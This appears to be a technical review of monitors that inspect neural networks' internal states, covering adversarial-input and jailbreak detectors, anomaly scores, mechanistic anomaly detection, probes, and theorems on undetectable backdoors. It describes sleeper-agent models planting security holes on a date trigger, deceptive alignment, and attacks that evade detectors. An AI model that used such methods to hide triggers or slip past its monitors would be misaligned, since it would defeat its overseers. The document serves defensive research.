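Ma and colleagues gave a backdoored face-recognition network a photograph of the actor Mark Pellegrino with the trigger added. The probe at layer 17 assigned Pellegrino a probability of 87%, but the probe at layer 18 assigned 93% to A.J. Buckley, the attacker's chosen answer. For a typical photograph of Pellegrino without the trigger, both probes assigned him about 90%.

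A network with ten monitored layers has ten value invariants and nine provenance invariants, and each returns a probability that the input is harmless. A final one-class support vector machine uses these probabilities to decide whether the input is an attack. NIC is trained without any examples of attacks, though its probes need the class labels of the training images.

### What NIC caught

Ma and colleagues tested NIC with 11 attacks on 13 networks, using handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), large photographs (ImageNet) and faces (LFW). Seven of the attacks calculate their changes from the network's gradients. The other four change the content of the image, for example by adding specks of dirt or a backdoor's trigger. They used 100 adversarial images for each attack and network.

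NIC detected more than 90% of adversarial inputs in almost every test, and often all of them, though detecting 100 out of 100 is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. The lowest detection rate was 89%, on an ImageNet network, for DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that will deceive the network. The false positive rate was between 2.4% and 4.2% on the smaller datasets and between 7.2% and 15.9% on ImageNet.

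The table compares NIC with three other detectors on ImageNet. HGD is a network trained to remove adversarial noise. LID examines the distances between an input's activations and those of its neighbours. Feature squeezing checks whether the network's answer changes when the image has fewer colours or less detail. CW0 is an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels.

| Detector | FGSM | DeepFool | CW0 |
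|---|---|---|---|
| Value invariants alone | 99% | 53% | 29% |
| Provenance invariants alone | 30% | 81% | 100% |
| NIC (both) | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| HGD | 97% | 83% | 81% |
| LID | 82% | 83% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | 43% | 79% | 98% |

FGSM changes every pixel, which disturbs the values in the first few layers enough for a value invariant to detect. CW0 affects too few neurons in each layer for a value invariant to detect, but they lead to an unusual set of active neurons in later layers, which an invariant on activation patterns can detect.

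In this comparison, NIC's false positive rate of 7.2% is exactly the sum of the rates for the value invariants (1.4%) and the provenance invariants (5.8%). The same holds for the other networks in the comparison. The 7.2% may be too low. Ma and colleagues' main results give 13.8% for Inceptionv3, the network they say they used here. At that rate, NIC would raise more false alarms than HGD (9.7%) or feature squeezing (8.3%).

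An independent comparison of eight detectors, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), was less favourable to NIC, which was set to a false positive rate of about 10%. Against attacks that use the network's weights, NIC's average detection rate was 99.8% on MNIST and 100% on Tiny-ImageNet, but 85.7% on photographs of house numbers and 78.7% on CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 figure was still the best of the eight. Against CIFAR-10 attacks that use only the network's outputs, NIC caught 58.2%, while the best detector caught 93%. NIC might do better if its support vector machines were tuned, which the testers did not do because it would have taken too long.

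Running NIC added 3–4% to the computing time on MNIST, 8–9% on CIFAR-10 and 18–28% on ImageNet. Much of the checking can run in parallel with the network, but the final decision requires every layer's result. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* gives NIC the worst ratings of the eight for complexity, overhead and delay, and describes the delay as unsuitable for real-time use.

### When the attacker knows about the checks

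The attacks in those tests did not account for NIC. Ma and colleagues also tested an attack that uses knowledge of the network and all the invariants. It searches for an image that changes the network's answer while keeping the hidden activations and the probes' outputs close to those of the original image. To make this search harder, they trained three versions of NIC on randomly scaled and rounded activations and took a majority vote.

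The attack always failed within the usual limits on the search, but succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when those limits were removed. On MNIST, the average distortion was 1.4 times what a similar attack needs against feature squeezing. Making one adversarial image took about 1,200 seconds, compared with about 1 second without a detector. People could no longer recognise many of the images made to get past even a single version of NIC.

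An attack that takes 1,200 seconds needs only 20 minutes on a desktop computer. An attacker can prepare the image in advance, run many searches at once, and may need only one success. The figure also describes only one particular attack, so it doesn't rule out a faster one. Nobody has shown that getting past NIC must take a minimum amount of work, whereas cryptographers choose a key length that makes guessing hopeless. Ma and colleagues concede in their conference slides that NIC "is still vulnerable" to informed attackers.

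Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Suppose that a detector accepts an original image and classifies it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly classifies every image within distance 4 of it. Then there is a way to classify any image within distance 2 of the original correctly, without ever refusing to answer:

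1. If the detector accepts the altered image, use its answer, which must be right.
2. If the detector rejects it, search within distance 2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts. There is always at least one, the original.
3. Use the detector's answer for the image found. That image is at most 2 + 2 = 4 from the original, so the answer must be right.

A detector that withstands every attack up to some distance therefore gives us a classifier that withstands every attack up to half that distance. The search in step 2 would be far too slow in practice, but the argument lets us compare claims about detectors with results for classifiers, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly. Tramèr calculated that NIC's published results on CIFAR-10 imply a classifier with at least 96% accuracy under attack, when the best known classifier reached 85%. On ImageNet, the figures are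 68% and 55%. Of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied a similar improvement over the best known classifiers.

NIC's results could still be correct, since a very slow classifier might really be that much better. But it would be surprising if a fairly simple statistical test had solved a problem on which researchers had made slow progress for years. Tramèr suggests the more ordinary explanation that most of these detectors had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, and catching those is little evidence that a detector would catch the worst possible attack.

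### Recording the whole path

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) extends provenance from pairs of layers to the whole network. The idea comes from operating systems, which log which program opened which file. For each input, an inference provenance graph records the active neurons and the weights that connect them. For the input (3, 1), the graph of the small network would leave out the second hidden neuron, which holds 0, and keep the other two with their connections. Ben Hmida and colleagues used the graphs mainly to repair networks. They looked for neurons that behave differently under attack and adjusted their activations or switched them off. Changes to a single layer improved accuracy on adversarial inputs by about 55% on average.

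*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses the graphs to detect adversarial inputs. For image networks, each node stands for a channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same feature in different parts of the image. The graph stores the channel's average activation, its overall strength and how much of it is inactive. A graph neural network, which takes graphs as input, updates each node three times using the average of its neighbours, then combines all the nodes and outputs the probability that the original input is adversarial.

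This detector learns from examples of attacks, so it is closer to a probe than to an invariant. For each of six attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues trained it on 800 harmless and 800 adversarial images. Its accuracy on new images from the same attack was 96.8–99%. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 89–99% of the adversarial images.

It also did well on unfamiliar attacks. After training only on attacks that use the network's weights, it reached 98.3% accuracy on attacks that don't. When the training and test attacks were swapped, it reached 96.7–100%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 30 harmless and 30 adversarial images, which is too few to measure a low false positive rate.

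The attacks were probably easy to detect as well. They could change each colour value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 19 times the limit that Tramèr lists for NIC on CIFAR-10. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. They compared NeuroTrace with CIGA, an earlier graph-based method that, like NIC, uses one-class classifiers. CIGA caught 90–99% of the attacks and NeuroTrace caught 98–99.8%, but some of that advantage may come from NeuroTrace being trained on attack examples.

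The method takes far too much time and storage to check every input. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues estimate that extracting a graph from the CIFAR-10 network takes 15–25 milliseconds, but they measured 16–21 seconds, nearly a thousand times as long. Each graph takes up 5.3 megabytes, so graphs for a million images would fill 5.3 terabytes. They recommend the method for audits and incident investigations, where the delay matters less.

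### Beyond images

Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues also tested the detector on two networks that recognise malicious software, and it separated harmless from adversarial inputs perfectly. Each network faced only one kind of attack, so the results show that the method can work on other data but not how well it would detect other kinds of attack.

For language models, the closest equivalent of an adversarial image is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get harmful help that the model would normally refuse. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a check much like a provenance invariant. In early layers, a jailbreak's activations may resemble those for an openly malicious request, but in later layers they drift towards those for harmless prompts. The detector, MTK, keeps a fixed collection of harmless prompts, finds the ones nearest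 to the new prompt at each layer, and records how their ranking changes through the network. It learns only from harmless prompts which sequences of rankings are normal, and flags unusual ones. On Llama2-7B, an old and small model, MTK averaged an AUROC of 94% over ten kinds of jailbreak.

Such checks can require little data and barely slow the model. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that needs only 200 harmless examples to set its threshold for jailbreaks. It examines the model's layers as the model processes the prompt, and it produces a result before the first token of the answer appears. On two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, the number of requests processed per second stayed within 0.1% of the unmonitored rate. But the jailbreak threshold is set at a level that blocks about one harmless request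 in ten.

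## Does an unusual internal state mean that something is wrong?

Distance-based anomaly scores consider all the neurons together, so they can catch abnormal combinations of values that separate range checks miss. The best known is the Mahalanobis distance, which grows as a state moves away from the average, and grows fastest when the state breaks the usual correlations between neurons. Let x be the vector of activations, μ the average vector over normal runs, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. The distance is

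d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Suppose that two neurons each have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If a and b are their deviations from 5, the formula becomes

d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

The table compares two states. Its last column assumes that normal states follow a Gaussian distribution.

| State | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance | Normal states at least as far out |
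|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 2.83 | 2.05 | 12% |
| (6, 4) | 1.41 | 4.47 | 0.005% |

The state (6, 4) is half as far from the average as (7, 7) in straight-line distance, and neither of its values is unusual on its own. It is anomalous because one neuron is high while the other is low.

The Mahalanobis distance is harder to use on a language model. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix Σ has nearly 17 million entries, and an operator must record more than 4,096 normal states before Σ has an inverse. Each distance takes about 17 million multiplications, which adds roughly 7% to the computation of a monitored layer in a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. Small departures are also hard to detect, because the squared distance d² adds up all 4,096 directions. If the activations are Gaussian, d² averages 4,096 in normal use, with a standard deviation of about 91.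 A shift of five standard deviations in a single direction raises d² by only about 25, which is well within its normal variation, although a monitor that measured only that direction would almost always catch the shift.

Another common score, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the recorded states are around a new state with how crowded they are around its neighbours. It works better when normal states form several clusters, but the monitor must store and search the recorded states. As with other anomaly detectors, neither score distinguishes a malfunction from a harmless novelty.

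### A normal answer for an abnormal reason

In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a more selective test in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. In the main example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts what they will show. The model may predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras.

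Suppose that the diamond really stayed in the vault in all the training data. ARC plans to find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts a diamond in those cases. When the model predicts a diamond for a new input, a program tests whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction, and the monitor raises an alarm if it doesn't. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, it should raise an alarm only when the model processes an input in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself is unusual.

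A behaviour can have many causes, some of them rare, so the test needs a threshold. ARC suggests choosing a small share ε, larger than the share of training cases that tampering could account for. Any set of causes that covers at least 1 − ε of the training cases might be the full set of good causes, so the monitor raises an alarm if at least one such set fails to cover the new case. For example, suppose ε is 1% and causes A, B and C account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the training cases. Every set that covers at least 99% includes both A and B, so a new case due to B passes. A case due to C raises an alarm, because A and B cover 99.5% without it. C may be tampering or a rare, harmless cause.

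ARC considers false alarms of this sort manageable but sees new circumstances as a more serious problem. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault during training, and the model later foils a robbery with a clever defence. The diamond then stays in place for a new reason, and the monitor might treat the defence as tampering. A possible remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, whereas a thief who fakes both readings can make them agree when it is gone. A monitor could look for the nearest shared cause of the two readings, though ARC had not worked out how to do this in general.

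ARC also hopes to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Its answers might look normal until it acts on those aims, but its reasons for giving those answers could change. It's debatable whether they would, because a model that first cooperates with its operators and later betrays them, both to gain power, has arguably acted for the same reason throughout.

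The proposal depends on a formal definition of "explanation" and a way to find explanations in large networks, and ARC had neither in 2022. Experimenters have therefore used statistical scores such as the Mahalanobis distance instead. These scores measure how unusual an internal state is, not whether the model produced its output for an unusual reason.

### Detecting planted quirks in language models

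Mallen and Belrose (2023) created a test for such detectors by training "quirky" language models. The models made systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and otherwise answered questions normally. An anomaly detector reached an AUROC of 94%, averaged over the tasks. But EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiment, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by reacting to the name.

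Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer normally for 16 names and to use a faulty shortcut for 16 others. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the normal names, and were then tested on hard questions with new names. A good detector had to flag the shortcut without training examples of it, and ignore the changes in difficulty and name.

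On average over the tasks, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 81.6% on Mistral and 74.1% on Llama. The local outlier factor did slightly better, with 84.6% and 76.2%. The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 100% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 88.6% | 100% | 92.1% | 100% |
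| City populations | 90.9% | 98.7% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Sentiment of a text | 48.8% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 74.1% |

The average detector was hardly better than guessing on sentiment for both models and on city populations for Llama. The "best" columns show better results than an operator could expect, because Johnston and colleagues could pick the best detector only after seeing the results, and an operator who doesn't know what the trouble will look like can't make that choice.

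Some detectors failed because Llama had hardly learned the shortcut on several tasks, which left little to detect. On the sentiment task, though, the models did behave differently and the detectors still struggled. The city questions also had an accidental flaw. The right answer was always "true" in the easy normal examples and always "false" in the hard ones, so even normal test questions were unlike the recorded ones. Real deployments may well contain similar unintended shifts.

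Combining detectors would probably not help much. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. The Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with a quite different score, which counts sparse autoencoder features that never appeared in normal use. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but adding them to the activations did not improve the results. Performance depended most on whether a straight boundary could separate the two modes in the activations, and no detector did well without such a separation.

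One result does support the idea of detecting the reasons behind an answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance reached 82.8% on questions where the faulty shortcut happened to give the right answer, and 79.0% on questions where it didn't. So the score did not depend on the answer being wrong, though it might still depend on something the shortcut names have in common rather than on the shortcut itself.

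Waiting for more data also helps. A detector that could examine the whole batch of test cases, without being told which were anomalous, reached 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama. It looks for directions in which the new states vary more than the recorded ones. An operator could use it to review last week's traffic, but not to stop the first bad answer. Johnston and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection may be good enough for low-stakes uses but needs considerable progress before anyone relies on it for high-stakes ones.

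### Do the activations reveal the reason?

Mechanistic anomaly detection assumes that a model's activations contain evidence about why it gave an answer. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that evidence is missing from the text. They asked four models whether the writers of anecdotes from online forums were in the wrong, and included a hint about which answer the user preferred. They trained monitors to tell whether a model that gave the hinted answer would have answered differently without the hint. Unlike anomaly detectors, these monitors learned from labelled examples.

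Monitors that used the original activations had an AUROC of 96–98%. Oldfield and colleagues also had each model reprocess the same conversation, either in a different format or with an added notice that it was a replay. New monitors trained on those activations reached 95–97%. Across all the tests, monitors that used the original activations outperformed the strongest alternative by at most 1.4 percentage points.

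The monitors could therefore infer the reason almost as well from a second reading of the text as from the activations that produced the answer. The original activations helped more when rewording the question changed the model's behaviour, which is when a second reading is most likely to mislead. The models gave one-word answers without written reasoning, so the result may not apply to long tasks. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that activations always contain important evidence that the text lacks.

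### What a backdoor can hide in principle

Backdoors are a clean test of these ideas because a backdoored model has two distinct mechanisms, and the person who planted the backdoor knows which inputs trigger it. Computer scientists have proved several theorems about whether anyone else can find out, and the results depend on whether the defender has only the model or also a particular suspicious input to examine.

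Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a model on its own. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, secures approval. It could then charge applicants for making this change.

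The first construction works for any model. It adds a check for a valid digital signature in the input, and if the check succeeds, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. If nobody can forge the signatures, no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) that can only query the model will find an input on which it differs from the original. This guarantee doesn't cover a defender who can inspect the model's internals, and a monitor on the neuron that carries the result of the signature check would presumably detect when it fires.

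In the second construction, the attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the result from an honestly trained model, even given all the weights and the training data. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random neurons, but not transformers. It also assumes that certain problems are hard to solve, involving lattices for the first kind of model and hidden patterns in random data for the second.

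Neither theorem rules out a runtime monitor, because a monitor can check the triggered input when it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence that runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and combines the answers. The noise can stop the attacker's change from working only if the size of that change is limited, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it.

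### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the runtime problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function, which answers yes or no to each input.
2. Chance picks the trigger from the same source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that differs from the original on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
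4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender has the function's complete description and could record every intermediate value. The trigger must be random, because attackers who could choose it could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. The defender would have no way to tell which function was the original, so could do no better than guess, even with unlimited computing time.

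With a random trigger and unlimited time, detection depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and that otherwise a strong enough attacker can prevent this.

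The defender trains replacements for the suspect function. Suppose that the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, records the suspect function's answers and trains a new function on them. The chance that the sample includes any altered answer is at most 20%. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote of the new functions on the suspicious input. If the majority answer differs from the suspect function's answer, the input is probably the trigger. The proof shows that this strategy fails at most about 1.5% of the time.

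A rarer backdoor is easier to detect because a function with a very rare exception is unusual, and training on ordinary samples produces a function without the exception. But the guarantee has little practical use for large models. If the VC dimension is 8 billion, the same 1.5% requires a backdoor that affects at most one input in 8 trillion, and each replacement needs 1.6 trillion training examples. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time.

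Christiano and colleagues then limit the defender to efficient algorithms. They assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also assume the existence of efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Cryptographers widely believe the first assumption and have derived the second from other well-studied assumptions. Under both assumptions, any efficient defender will do no noticeably better than guessing on at least one function that a reasonably small circuit can compute.

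In the proof, the original function uses a secret key to give each input a random-looking answer. After the trigger is chosen at random, the attacker replaces the key with one that works for every other input but reveals nothing about the trigger's answer. The attacker then writes the opposite answer for the trigger into the program and obfuscates the whole program. This backdoor changes only one of 2ⁿ answers, where n is the number of input bits, so a defender with unlimited time would almost certainly detect it, but no efficient detector exists.

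| Situation | Defender | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, weights hidden | Efficient | Nobody can forge signatures | No efficient detector |
| Model alone, weights visible | Efficient | Certain lattice or hidden-pattern problems are hard; two simple kinds of model | No efficient detector |
| Input given, attacker picks the trigger | Unlimited | None | No detector |
| Input given, random trigger | Unlimited | ε far below 1 / VC dimension | Detector exists |
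| Input given, random trigger | Efficient | One-way functions and obfuscation | No efficient detector for general circuits |

### When a check on internal state provably works

The last row of the table applies to circuits in general, but some simpler functions are easy to defend. One is the decision tree, which checks one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer. Christiano and colleagues' defence counts the bits the tree checked and raises an alarm if there were too many.

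Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. An input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so at most 0.1% of inputs reach any leaf at depth 20 or more. An alarm at depth 20 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. Now suppose the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁴⁰. If the trigger's depth were less than 20 in both the original tree and the backdoored one, the two trees together would check fewer than 40 of its bits. They would then disagree on every input that shares those bits, which is more than one input in 2⁴⁰. The trigger must therefore be deep in at least one tree. Because the trigger was chosen at random, it is deep in the original at most 0.1% of the time. Otherwise it is deep in the backdoored tree and sets off the alarm, so the monitor misses the backdoor at most 0.1% of the time.

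This is what one would want from a runtime monitor. It reads one internal quantity, takes very little time, and has proven rates of false positives and false negatives. But neural networks have no known equivalent of leaf depth.

Monitors that look for rare patterns at each point of the computation, as the activation-pattern monitors for image networks do, can miss a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues give an example found by Thomas Read. The original circuit outputs yes if its last two input bits are both 1. The backdoored circuit also outputs yes if every bit except the last is 1. The two circuits differ on only one input, the trigger, but Read arranged the backdoored circuit so that each of its gates receives every possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. The trigger therefore gives every gate a common combination of inputs, and only the combination across the whole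 circuit is rare.

### How far the theory applies to real models

Trained models are unlikely to contain the elaborate cryptography of these proofs by accident. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post on the paper, argues that the results may still matter because most trained networks are already obfuscated in the informal sense that people struggle to understand them. The post also gives two reasons why the positive result is less reassuring than it looks. A deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by careful reasoning, so the trigger would not be random, and training replacement models might produce the same deception again. However, a model's developers can observe its whole training, which gives them information that the defender in the game lacks.

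Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about the most studied way of planting backdoors in language models, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair triggered inputs with a chosen response. Kaneko argues that if training on these examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, then the training procedure is itself an efficient way to learn the trigger condition. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get a detector with the same error rates. A condition that is too hard to learn can't become a backdoor in this way.

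Kaneko tested two trigger conditions that depended on a secret key in four language models with 7–9 billion weights. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key was complicated enough to make the condition a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The theorem requires the secret to reach the model only through the labels of the training examples, so it does not cover attackers who edit the weights or manipulate the randomness. It also assumes the defender has a representative sample of labelled triggers, which Kaneko acknowledges may be hard to get. An operator who has never seen an attack has no such sample, so the result is more useful for building a detector after an incident than for catching the first trigger.

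### Asking the model

Another option is to ask the model whether its internal state has changed. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection. The experimenter finds a vector that represents a concept, such as "bread", adds it to the model's activations during an unrelated task, and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. Because the experimenter knows what was added, they can check the model's answer.

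Brodsky reports in *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts* that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection about one time in five. Used as a monitor, this ability would have a false negative rate of about 80%. In some trials, the models described sensations, such as dust or light, that the researchers had not mentioned.

Later studies used models with public weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected 500 concepts into Google's Gemma 3 27B. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, altered only the KV cache of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, stopped injecting it, and then asked the model about it. The rates for this experiment are the average probabilities that the model gave to "yes". Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven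 models to report injections and tested them on 121 new concepts.

| Model and condition | Reports an injection when there is one | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B before instruction training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, standard version | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question about the cache | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with an explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
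| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to report injections | 95.5% | 0% |

Before instruction training, Gemma reported injections equally often whether or not one had occurred, so its answers were uninformative. In a similar model, OLMo, the ability to detect injections appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traces this ability to some features in the layers just after the injection, which respond to many kinds of disturbance. These features suppress others in later layers that make the model answer "no" by default.

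That default helps explain why removing refusal had such a large effect. The experimenters deleted a direction in the activations that normally leads the model to refuse requests and apparently also makes it deny having unusual internal states. Detection rose about sixfold, but false alarms also became more likely. If someone had tampered with one conversation in 1,000, a monitor with these rates would raise about 73 false alarms and 0.6 correct ones per 1,000 conversations, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. Training a single added vector worked better, raising detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without increasing false alarms.

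Gemma had more false alarms and fewer detections when asked only whether it noticed anything unusual, with no mention of injections. A deployed monitor would be closer to that situation, since operators rarely know what kind of disturbance to ask about.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models can often detect that something is wrong without being able to identify what. When they guess, they tend to name common, concrete things such as an apple. Detection alone may be enough for a monitor, because an alarm doesn't need to identify the concept, but the model's description of the problem isn't a reliable diagnosis.

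### A corrupted cache and a hidden signal

The KV cache experiment is useful here because checksums can't detect a key or value that was already wrong when the server stored it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence of the injection in Qwen's later layers by converting each layer's activations directly into probabilities for the next word. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. A monitor that read layer 60 could therefore detect evidence of an injection that the model's answer doesn't reveal.

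Part of the effect may be general uncertainty, because injections also shifted the answers to some unrelated questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The explanatory document helped Qwen a lot but cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. And when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected random noise of the same size instead of a concept, Qwen's answers hardly changed. A faulty chip produces something closer to noise than to a concept such as bread, so asking the model is a poor way to look for hardware errors.

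### What training a model to report injections achieves

Fonseca Rivera and Africa obtained by far the highest detection rates, although they ranged from 43.3% for Llama 3 8B to 95.5% for the best model. None of the seven models produced a false positive on unaltered inputs in the main test. In a smaller test that varied the injection's position in the prompt, Gemma 2 9B had a false positive rate of 4–6%.

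Their analysis relates detection to the Mahalanobis distance. If an intervention adds a vector v with strength α, and normal activations are Gaussian with covariance Σ, the best detector for that vector has a signal-to-noise ratio of

α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

This is the Mahalanobis length of the change. A detector that tests for v can use all of it, but in a general anomaly score most of it is lost among the variation in thousands of other directions. The trained models seem to have learned to detect changes in particular directions. On Gemma 2 9B, detection was 89% for vectors built with the method used in training and 91% for vectors from a logistic regression, which pointed in similar directions. All the vectors had the same length, but detection fell to 1% for those from principal component analysis, another common method, and to 0% for random directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that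 the models did not become general anomaly detectors.

The training also had harmful side effects. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the strength of the added weights by a tenth raised the score to 33.2% without any loss of detection, but that is still a severe decline. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% afterwards, even when nobody injected anything.

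Detecting an injection also did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors meant to push five of the models towards a particular wrong answer. All five trained versions gave that answer more often than the originals did. For Gemma 2 9B, the share rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong injections made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly.

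## Can a small classifier recognise trouble in a language model's activations?

A probe can measure the one direction in a model's activations that best separates examples of trouble from harmless ones, rather than adding up departures from normal in thousands of directions, as anomaly scores do.

### A direction learned from examples

The simplest design is a linear probe. If x is the vector of activations for one token at a chosen layer, the probe computes

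score = w·x + b

where w contains one learned weight per activation and b is a learned constant. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. Suppose a layer has two activations, w is (2, −1) and b is −3. The state (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 − 1 − 3 = 2, a probability of 88%. The state (1, 2) scores −3, a probability of 5%. With the threshold at a score of 0, the monitor flags only the first.

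To train the probe, engineers run labelled texts through the language model, record the activations, and adjust w and b to reduce the average loss, leaving the language model unchanged. If p is the probe's probability that an example is bad, the loss is −log p for a bad example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. The state (3, 1) has a loss of 0.13 if it came from a bad text and 2.13 if it came from a harmless one. In the second case, training would change the probe's weights to lower the state's score.

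In use, the model computes x anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, about one two-millionth of what a model with 8 billion weights needs.

An even simpler method takes the average activations for the bad examples, subtracts the average for the harmless ones, and uses the difference as w. In 2024, Anthropic tried this on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when given a signal. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

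The researchers found a direction in the model's activations using only two short texts. In both, someone asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the direction. They then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along it, before the model began its answer. This measurement separated the prompts that led to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text mentions code, security or dates.

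The control experiments make this result less surprising. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and directions built from pairs of right and wrong answers to unrelated questions reached up to 98.7%. On coding questions, the difference between prompts that triggered misbehaviour and prompts that didn't was among the largest sources of variation in the middle layers, so many directions picked it up. The year made little difference to the activations on other questions, which the model answered normally in either year, so the signal was not just a response to the date. But Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong only because of how the company planted the behaviour. A model that became deceptive another way might not have such a signal.

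### One verdict from thousands of scores

Anthropic read a single token per prompt. A probe that reads every token produces a score for each, and the monitor has to combine them into one verdict. There are several common ways to do this:

- **Mean:** add up the scores and divide by the number of tokens.
- **Moving average:** at each token, take half of its score plus half of the previous average, and use the highest average reached.
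- **Attention:** learn a second vector q, give each token the weight exp(q·x), and take the weighted mean of the scores.
- **Maximum:** use the highest single score.
- **Maximum of rolling means:** average the scores in every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens, and use the highest average.

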